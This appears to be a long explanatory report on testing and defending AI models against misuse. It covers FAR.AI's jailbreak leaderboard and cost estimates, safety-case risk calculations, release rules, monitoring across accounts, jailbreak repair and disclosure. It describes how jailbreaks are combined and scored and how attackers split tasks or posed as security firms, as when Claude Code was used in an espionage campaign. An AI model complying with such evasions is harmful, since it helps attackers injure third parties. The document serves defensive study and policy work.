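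Grading jailbreak attempts has become harder as models have changed. Researchers used to count a jailbreak as successful if the answer opened with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help with that". Gleave points out that OpenAI now trains its models to answer dangerous questions with safe information, so a request for help with explosives might get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians. An answer can also open with an apology and then supply everything the attacker wanted. The grader therefore has to judge the whole answer.

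The team should set the stopping rule before anyone sees a result, because a developer eager to release a model may be tempted to stop after a week in which testers find little. For the example service, the rule might be: "The test ends after 3,000 randomly chosen attacks and 400 hours of expert work. If anyone finds a universal jailbreak, we repair the safeguards and start again with attacks the repair team has not seen." Repeating the old attacks would mainly test whether the developer had blocked those particular ones.

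### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of the safeguards on four hosted models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*, with enough detail to check most of the choices above. They imitated an attacker who has an automated tool and money for queries but does not adapt. They excluded adaptive attacks because running them against so many requests would have cost too much.

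The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The report calls each combination a variant.

The requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each field had 72 requests, half of them openly malicious and half asking for technical details without giving a motive. The team avoided technical requests that would become innocent if the person left out the reason for asking.

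To save money, the team tested each variant in three rounds, separately for each model and field:

1. It tried the variant on 8 requests and dropped it if fewer than half succeeded.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again required half to succeed.
3. It tried the remaining variants on all 72 requests, and called a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent, or 54.

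The first round needed 240,000 attempts across the four models. Testing every variant on every request would have taken 2.16 million.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random variants | Found among 500 expert variants | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,000 |

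The raw counts understate the effect of expert guidance, because the expert had half as many tries. With expert guidance, the share of variants that worked rose from 6.3 to 77 per cent for Grok and from 1.8 to 46 per cent for Gemini, although the expert had not tailored the attacks to either model. The expert's variants did well in mostly the same fields as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A random search may therefore be enough to find out where a model is weak, but it gives a poor estimate of how often attacks can succeed there.

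Again, a model's refusals of direct requests were of little use in predicting how well it would resist jailbreaks. The team gave each model all 360 requests without a jailbreak, ten times each. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave usable help at least once on only one request, and Grok did so on 15.

Timm and colleagues turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if none of these techniques, and no easily found combination of them, can reliably get usable help in the five fields. Every defence a developer would need to meet it is already public and in use at other companies, so failing is strong evidence that the developer left out an available defence. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model is secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, likewise calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

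### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages. FAR.AI divided what it had spent on the random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The whole search therefore cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten finds may be small variations on the same trick. Appendix B of the report instead estimates what an attacker would spend to find the first one and confirm that it works reliably:

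cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* ÷ *W*) × *R*

The attacker tests variants one at a time, and each attempt costs *c* on average. The attacker first tries each variant on 8 requests, then tests the share *s* that succeed on at least half of them further, up to a total of 103 requests each. The attacker needs 103 requests to tell a jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time from one that works 75 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the stronger one.

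*N* is the number of variants in the pool and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so *N* ÷ *W* is the average number the attacker has to try. *R* corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful variants share no techniques beyond those that every variant uses, and it rises as they share more, because a pool with only one real weakness is harder to search than a pool with the same number of unrelated successes.

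Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10 per cent of variants pass the short test, 50 of 1,000 would pass both tests, and *R* is 2. Each variant then takes 17.5 attempts on average and the attacker tries 20 variants, so the cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 20 × 2, or $35. Without the short test, each variant would take 103 attempts and the total cost would be about six times as high.

Finding a first jailbreak by this method costs between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the field, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. The exception is biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini by both methods, and remained so when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions. The order of the fields is less stable. FAR.AI named cyber as Grok's weakest field in its announcement because the average jailbreak found there cost only $24, but in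 the appendix cyber is the most expensive of the four fields where the search found one.

These prices cover only queries, not the work of building the tool, the attacker's time or the cost of replacing banned accounts. Timm and colleagues therefore present them as a way to compare models rather than as what a given attacker would pay. Another team with the same tool can repeat the dollar estimates, which is an advantage over the hours of expert work that Davies counts.

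### What the grader missed

Three automated graders assessed every answer. One judged whether the model had complied, another judged whether the answer addressed the request, and the third scored how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three.

To check the graders, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. In biology they missed 20 of the 60 real successes. The true error rates may be slightly higher, because the team rechecked only the 84 labels that disagreed with the graders. It changed 18 of those to match the graders, but didn't recheck labels that might have been wrong in the same way as the graders.

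The graders miss a third of successes, so a biological jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 48, below the 54 needed to meet the 75 per cent pass mark. If the grading errors were independent, it would reach 54 only about 8 per cent of the time, but they probably are not, since some jailbreaks may produce answers that are easier to grade than others. The graders did not miss every universal jailbreak, since the expert's variants yielded ten biological ones for Grok 4.3, the previous version. But finding none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weak evidence that their biological safeguards hold.

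Some independent evidence suggests that biology is better defended. When the team sent the biological requests directly, all four developers' systems blocked at least 80 per cent of them before the model produced any answer. Google's system blocked almost nothing in the other fields, which is where the team found Gemini's jailbreaks. Other defences can also work. OpenAI's system blocked at most 20 per cent of direct chemical, nuclear and explosives requests before the model answered, but the team still found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

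The graders missed some successful jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini, so the true number is probably higher than they counted. Nobody knows how many successes they miss for Claude and GPT, because the hand-labelled sample contained no real successes among its 100 answers each from two earlier versions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The labellers first marked five of the GPT-5.5 answers as successes that the graders had missed, but they reversed all five when they looked again without seeing the earlier verdicts.

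Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The labellers were not specialists in the five fields and judged only whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess. Gleave cites one study in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92 per cent, and a later one in which newer models lost almost no accuracy. He advises developers not to rely on this loss of accuracy for safety.

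Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right, and severity is hard to judge from FAR.AI's numbers because they lack a check on accuracy. But Timm and colleagues do not claim a full assessment, and the objection does not explain why the same variants worked hundreds of times on Gemini and never on two of its competitors.

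### When testers find nothing

Finding no jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants does not mean that none exist. If a share *p* of the whole pool works, the chance that 1,000 random picks all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.3 per cent:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 1,000 tries without a success, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true share of combinations that work is below about 0.3 per cent. This estimate uses the *rule of three*, which sets the upper limit at roughly 3 ÷ *n* after *n* tries without a success. If the share were 0.3 per cent, a pool of 100 million combinations would contain 300,000 working jailbreaks, and someone picking at random would need about 330 tries on average to find one. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 tries without a success.

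The calculation assumes that the testers would recognise every success. If the short first round and the graders together caught only half of the jailbreaks that worked, the limit would double to 0.6 per cent. The 500 expert variants do not lower the limit, because the expert did not choose them at random.

The rule of three also produces the $14,000 figure. With no finds, *W* in the cost formula would be zero and the cost would be infinite, so Timm and colleagues set *W* to 3, the highest number consistent with finding nothing. This gives the same $14,200 for every model and field without a find, including biology for Grok and Gemini. The figure mostly reflects the size of the test. If the team had tried twice as many variants and still found nothing, it would have roughly doubled, even though the safeguards would have been no stronger.

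By FAR.AI's own grading, random combinations of 67 known techniques, used without adapting them, succeed against Claude Fable 5 less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. This result doesn't cover attacks outside that pool, such as the UK AI Security Institute's adaptive attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which used far less than $14,000 worth of queries. Gleave estimates that a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks.

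### Choosing the attackers

Developers can attack their own systems, pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, invite government testers or run automated tests. Each method misses weaknesses, some of which another method can find.

| Testers | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Flaws that require knowledge of the design; problems early enough to fix before release | Assumptions the team shares with the designers |
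| Bounty hunters | Unusual ideas from many people | Failures the rules do not reward; jailbreaks that finders keep for themselves |
| Government testers | Failures relevant to national security, with less commercial pressure to report success | Problems that appear after a short test, or in versions they never see |
| Automated tests | Known weaknesses and their combinations; weaknesses that return after an update | New kinds of attack, and answers the grader misjudges |

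An in-house team can start testing before a model is finished and can look inside the system when an attack works. But its employer wants to release the model, so outsiders have reason to discount a good result unless they can see how the team tested and how it decided when to stop.

A bounty brings in people with no such interest, but its results depend on the prize and on who takes part. Gleave compares a good jailbreak to a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. A zero-day can be worth more to its finder if it stays secret. Thousands of hours of attempts without a winner may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the best attackers stayed away. When Anthropic tested one version of its classifiers, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks.

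Government testers can work openly with the developer or in secret. GAO tested its four chatbots in secret, so the results give a realistic picture of what investigators could get. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO assigned each chatbot at random to the bomb or the electrical grid. GAO's published summary labels the results by letter without naming the products, so readers cannot use it to rank the four.

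GAO obtained a feasible plan from both Claude and ChatGPT, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the versions available that June. The two results are compatible because GAO needed only one plan and its investigators could keep trying for hours, whereas FAR.AI was looking for a fixed prompt that would work on three-quarters of a field. A developer who looks only for universal jailbreaks can miss weaknesses that would let someone get help with a single project.

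Only automated tests are cheap enough to repeat on every new version. They can also reuse attacks that people have discovered. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from 19 public competitions and reports the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on OpenAI's model and 12 on Google's.

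A developer with a limited budget can run the automated tests first and fix what they find, so that expensive experts do not spend time on known weaknesses. The experts should then be free to adapt their attacks, and the developer can add any that succeed to the automated tests for the next version.

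## Turning test results into a release decision

Red-team results measure how hard a system is to break. A developer still has to judge whether that is hard enough, given how many people will try and how much harm a successful attack could do. The developer can set out this judgement in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition comes from a British defence standard quoted by Shah and colleagues.

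If a model is too weak to help with serious harm even without safeguards, the developer can rely on that alone, as OpenAI did after its worst-case test of gpt-oss. For a more capable model, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the risk low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out this harder argument for a hypothetical hosted assistant.

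### From attacker effort to risk

The main claim in their example is that the assistant does not add more than a chosen amount of expected harm of one kind, such as harm from biological weapons. It depends on three narrower claims:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular path to harm.
- The risk on that path stays below the threshold as long as the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its own rules for testing and repair.
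- The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

Clymer and colleagues support the last claim with the developer's commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But Anthropic mistakenly disabled its own biological filters for contractors, with no outsider involved, so a real safety case should include evidence that the filters are running.

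The second claim needs the most evidence. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, would need. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the protected assistant. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards, and plots how many requests each tester fulfils against the time spent.

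Banning the testers would cut the test short, so the developer lets them continue and adds the delay each ban would have caused. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts allow for illegal methods this team cannot try. Testers may start with the easiest requests, an advantage a real attacker would not have. Testers earn more for breaking the safeguards and hold no shares in the company.

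The developer then uses the extra time to estimate the risk. Suppose a person who needs *r* answers can use *Q* of them a day, and getting past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days. Then:

chance of success with safeguards after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = chance without safeguards after *r*/*Q* days

The safeguards make the same progress take longer. In an invented example, a novice needs 300 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 60 days without safeguards. Finding jailbreaks adds another 60 days, and 15 bans add two days each, for a total of 150 days. If only a tenth of the people willing to spend 60 days would spend 150, the safeguards stop 90 per cent of them. Clymer and colleagues make the same adjustment for attempts of every length.

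### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 200 people a year would each spend 60 days trying to carry out a biological attack. Without AI 0.1 per cent of them would succeed, and with unrestricted AI 1 per cent would:

- successes without AI: 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year
- successes with unrestricted AI: 200 × 0.01 = 2 a year
- successes added by AI: 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 a year

Safeguards that stop 90 per cent of these people from getting AI help reduce the added successes to 0.18 a year. If each success kills or seriously injures 100 people, the expected harm is 18 casualties a year. A developer with a limit of 50 casualties a year would release the assistant.

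Now suppose that half of the people stopped by the safeguards find an equally able model without any. That adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.8, or 0.81 successes, and brings the total to about 1 success, or 99 casualties a year. The general formula is:

added casualties = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *f*] × *D*

*N* is the number of people who try, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are their chances of success without AI and with unrestricted AI, *s* is the share the safeguards stop, *f* is the share of those stopped who find another model, and *D* is the number of casualties per success. The table shows how the starting result of 18 changes when one input is changed at a time.

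| Input | Basis | Change | Added casualties a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | Expert guess | 200 to 1,000 | 90 |
| Success without AI | Expert guess | 0.1% to 0.5% | 10 |
| Success with unrestricted AI | Capability tests and expert judgement | 1% to 3% | 58 |
| Share stopped by safeguards | Red-team tests and a guess about persistence | 90% to 70% | 54 |
| Share of those stopped who switch | Guess, informed by tests of rival models | 0% to 50% | 99 |
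| Casualties per success | Expert guess | 100 to 300 | 54 |

Every change except the second raises the result above the limit. The second lowers AI's contribution because more people would succeed without AI, although the total number of successes rises.

The red team measures only part of the safeguards' effect. It can estimate that the safeguards delay an attacker by 90 days, but experts have to guess how many attackers would give up. If a third of attackers persisted instead of a tenth, the safeguards would stop only 67 per cent and the result would be 60 casualties.

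Errors in the inputs also multiply. Tripling the number of people, the chance that AI adds and the share who get past the safeguards would raise the result from 18 to 486. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution produces false alarms and burdens developers.

The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find how good the safeguards must be. To keep casualties within 50, the safeguards must stop at least 72 per cent of the 200 people, or 94 per cent if 1,000 people try. If half of those stopped can switch to another model, even perfect safeguards leave 90 casualties in the 200-person case, so no single developer can keep the total below 50.

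### Choosing a decision rule

A developer using a *fixed threshold* sets a limit before seeing the results. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets limits on capability instead of casualties. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model with Critical capability also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

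The rule makes it harder for a developer to lower its standards just because it wants to release a model or a rival has been careless. However, "sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgement, and a developer can change its own rules. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had called its safety rulebook outdated and begun rewriting it as its models approached the Critical level. OpenAI was tightening its controls, but a company under more commercial pressure could use the same freedom to loosen them.

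A *marginal-risk* rule counts only the harm that the release adds. In the example, if the assistant did not exist and half of the 200 people used the rival model, AI would add 90 casualties. Releasing the protected assistant would raise this to 99, so its marginal risk is 9 casualties. This is the best measure of what the decision changes. But if two developers offer equally able, unprotected models to all 200 people, each model has a marginal risk of zero, even though together they add 180 casualties.

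OpenAI's framework includes a limited version of this rule. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. It measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021, so later releases by rivals cannot make a new model look safer.

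A *minimum standard of practice* requires recognised precautions, whatever the estimated harm. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is an example for jailbreaks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists precautions that appear in developers' policies, including conditions for halting development, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, and internal and external oversight. Outsiders can check many of these precautions without guessing how many people want to commit an attack. But a developer can take every precaution on the list and still exceed its harm limit if enough people attempt one.

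Developers can combine the rules. A developer that fails the minimum standard probably lacks reliable test results for a risk estimate. A developer that passes can apply its fixed threshold to the harm people do with its own assistant, which is 18 casualties in the example whether or not a rival exists. It should still publish both the marginal figure and the total, because governments may be able to act on a total that no company controls.

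### How developers decide now

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" required for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

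Anthropic applied a minimum standard that rises with a model's capability. It delayed some launches because its safeguards fell short, which is good evidence that a weak test result can affect a commercial decision. The company also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the decision into stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

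During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. In internal deployment, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and installs the same misuse classifiers it uses for the public. Before external deployment, it runs automated attacks and reviews alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

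OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. These guidelines cover training, so a release decision also needs an argument about misuse, like the one Clymer and colleagues describe.

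### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted. Developers that sign the code must define what level of risk they will accept, determine whether the model meets it, and use the result to decide whether to proceed (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must also put in safeguards that bring the risk down to that level.

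The law firm BCLP says signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice". Under the chapter, each developer proposes its own level of acceptable risk, so two developers could use different limits for the same danger.

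California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to TensorFeed, its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves this purpose and also summarises how the company follows the EU code. The severe harms it covers include a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

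Under that framework, OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification. The second requirement is especially useful for a misuse safety case. In the example, the developer could list attempts rising to 1,000 a year, or the release of a capable rival model with no safeguards, as a reason to reopen the decision.

### Developers grading their own work

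Critics object that a developer chooses the threshold, supplies many of the guesses and profits from a favourable answer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets company leaders reject recommendations from the internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. Even honest experts may prefer lower risk estimates when higher ones would stop a launch.

Developers have responded by bringing in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access".

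These outsiders still depend on the company for access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published the areas it wants assessors to test and the principles it wants them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable when publication would reveal a working jailbreak, but it is harder to defend if the company releases the model before customers and regulators learn that an assessor found a serious problem.

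External requirements could make assessors less dependent on the developer's goodwill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. OpenAI supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI regulation.

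The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is necessary but insufficient, and considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". An independent assessor would not settle that disagreement, because it is partly about how much risk is acceptable. Assessors can repeat a red-team test, but they may not know any better than the developer how many people will attempt an attack. Governments may know more about this, and they have a stronger claim to set a limit on behalf of the people at risk.

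### When the evidence goes out of date

A safety case can become wrong overnight if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore require red-teamers to keep attacking the system after release and to look for new jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

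They tested whether a month was short enough by simulating a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because novices still had to do months of work. In the invented example, assuming that harm is spread evenly over time, a month without effective safeguards would raise the year's expected casualties from 18 to about 32, which is still below the limit of 50.

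The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak does not increase the number of attempts, but a widely publicised one might. The EU code's reassessment, which BCLP says is due at least every 12 months, is much too infrequent to be the only check. A one-month limit for repairing safeguards can also be too slow when the harmful help takes hours instead of months. GAO's investigators, for example, got their attack plans within hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

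## Monitoring, repairing and guarding the system after release

Clymer and colleagues' one-month limit for repairs is useful only if the developer notices that its safeguards have failed. A developer that judges each exchange separately may miss the failure, because a patient attacker can make sure no single request looks alarming.

### Looking across exchanges and accounts

Misuse can be detected from the pattern of a user's requests, such as many similar requests that fail when someone is probing a filter, or many innocent-looking ones when someone has split up a harmful project. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language operators who asked ChatGPT for help with malicious software. When it blocked their direct requests, they asked for coding help one step at a time.

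Suppose the example service has a million customers, 20 of them attackers. Some requests contain a small warning sign, such as a question about another organisation's network, that is three times as likely in an attacker's request as in anyone else's. If each sign counts as independent evidence, then:

odds that the customer is an attacker after *n* signs = 3ⁿ ÷ 50,000

One sign raises the odds from 1 in 50,000 to 3 in 50,000, which is far too low to act on. Ten signs raise them to slightly better than even, and 12 to more than ten to one. (Requests without the sign lower the odds a little, which the formula ignores.)

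Real signs are not independent, since a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, may ask such questions all day. An attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts. If 12 signs are split evenly across six accounts, each account has only two, and the odds for each are 9 in 50,000. The developer therefore has to link accounts, for example through shared payment details or nearly identical prompts.

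### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

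The operators chose the targets and built software that divided the work among many copies of Claude. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected login details and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It also kept records that let operators easily take over from one another. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

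Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

The operators persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Their software also gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. A more accurate classifier would not have solved this problem if it read one task at a time, because a real penetration tester might have sent the same request.

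Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but does not describe the exact signal. Other features of the traffic were also visible only across many exchanges. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than a person could type. An attacker could hide this by working more slowly, but would then reach fewer targets.

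Anthropic spent the next ten days establishing the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group worked undetected. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

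This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the hackers used and which could see only what they did with Claude. Still, the case is good evidence that safeguards need to cover more than one request at a time. Detection after days or weeks may be soon enough to stop a novice whose biological project takes months, but it was too late for the organisations that had already lost data.

### Banning influence operations

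Influence operations are even harder to recognise from single requests, because much of the work is ordinary writing. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees wrote much of its published research themselves and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

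The Iranian operators posed as seven invented journalists and offered small and medium-sized publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft the messages to editors. They also used it to write social media comments, which attracted little attention.

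An editor's inbox contains many honest messages that look just like these. OpenAI had additional evidence because operators also used ChatGPT to write reports on their work. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that the Russian accounts appeared to use it mostly for reports to their superiors. OpenAI checked the successes claimed in those reports against what had appeared in public. Its investigator Ben Nimmo similarly told reporters about an earlier Chinese case that OpenAI could not have connected certain tweets and web articles without seeing how the operators used AI (Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025)).

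The bans probably inconvenienced the operators without stopping them. OpenAI said that both operations closely resembled operations from before AI, with AI making some tasks easier. Both groups had already used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned a year after OpenAI had exposed it and also tried other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages. Each developer may therefore see only part of an operation. Sharing evidence helps, but it also gives more companies information about customers.

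### The cost in privacy

The access that lets a developer read a propagandist's reports also lets it read other customers' conversations, such as a patient's questions about an illness. Suppose the example service's monitoring catches 18 of the 20 attackers and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other customers. Staff who review the flagged accounts will read the private conversations of about 100 innocent people to find those 18 attackers.

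Monitoring over time also requires storing past exchanges. If the service keeps every exchange for 90 days, it holds 900 million of them, which hackers could steal or a court could demand. Deleting them sooner protects customers but can prevent later investigations, such as Anthropic's search of its unfiltered contractor chats.

A developer can make monitoring less intrusive by having software read the traffic first and letting staff open an account's history only for a recorded reason. It can also delete most conversations quickly and keep only flagged ones for longer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists principles for data retention among the goals the company completed in April 2026. Some customers will still find any monitoring unacceptable and can run an open-weight model privately, although attackers can do the same.

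### Repairing a jailbreak

Monitoring, red teams and outside researchers all turn up jailbreaks that the developer then has to fix. A repair has five steps:

1. **Receive the report.** Someone confirms its arrival, ranks its severity and sends it to the team that can fix it.
2. **Reproduce the jailbreak.** One failed attempt proves little. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, five attempts will all fail 59 per cent of the time, but 30 attempts will all fail only about 4 per cent of the time.
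3. **Patch the system.** The developer can block the reported prompt or switch off the affected feature at once. A more lasting repair usually means retraining a classifier on many variations of the attack.
4. **Test for new false alarms.** The team runs the new classifier on harmless exchanges that the old one allowed. If it blocks none of 30,000, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that it will wrongly block fewer than one more in 10,000. In the example service, that could still mean up to 1,000 more blocked exchanges a day.
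5. **Check related attacks.** Testers try variations that the repair team has not seen, in other languages and through every product that uses the model. They also search stored traffic for people who used the jailbreak before the repair.

Developers disagree about how quickly they can fix jailbreaks. Google has said that doing so takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 supports their claim, although it caused more false alarms. An automated attack like the one the UK AI Security Institute described in February 2026 could search for a new jailbreak after each repair.

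### Reporting jailbreaks and reporting software flaws

People who find flaws in ordinary software have an established way to report them. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has received reports, helped the affected companies agree on fixes and then published advisories. The finder traditionally keeps the flaw secret for a few months but can warn affected parties privately, and no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

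Rich Barton-Cooper of the AI safety organisation MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argue that people who find jailbreaks need a similar system. In August 2026 they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report one. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies relied on bounty programmes. Researchers had to be accepted into these programmes, sign a secrecy agreement and have their work graded by criteria they could not see.

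Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks that the company had already fixed. Neither company's agreement made clear whether someone who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models could warn the other companies.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. Google instead pointed users to feedback buttons in its products, which gave them no way to describe the jailbreak method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply.

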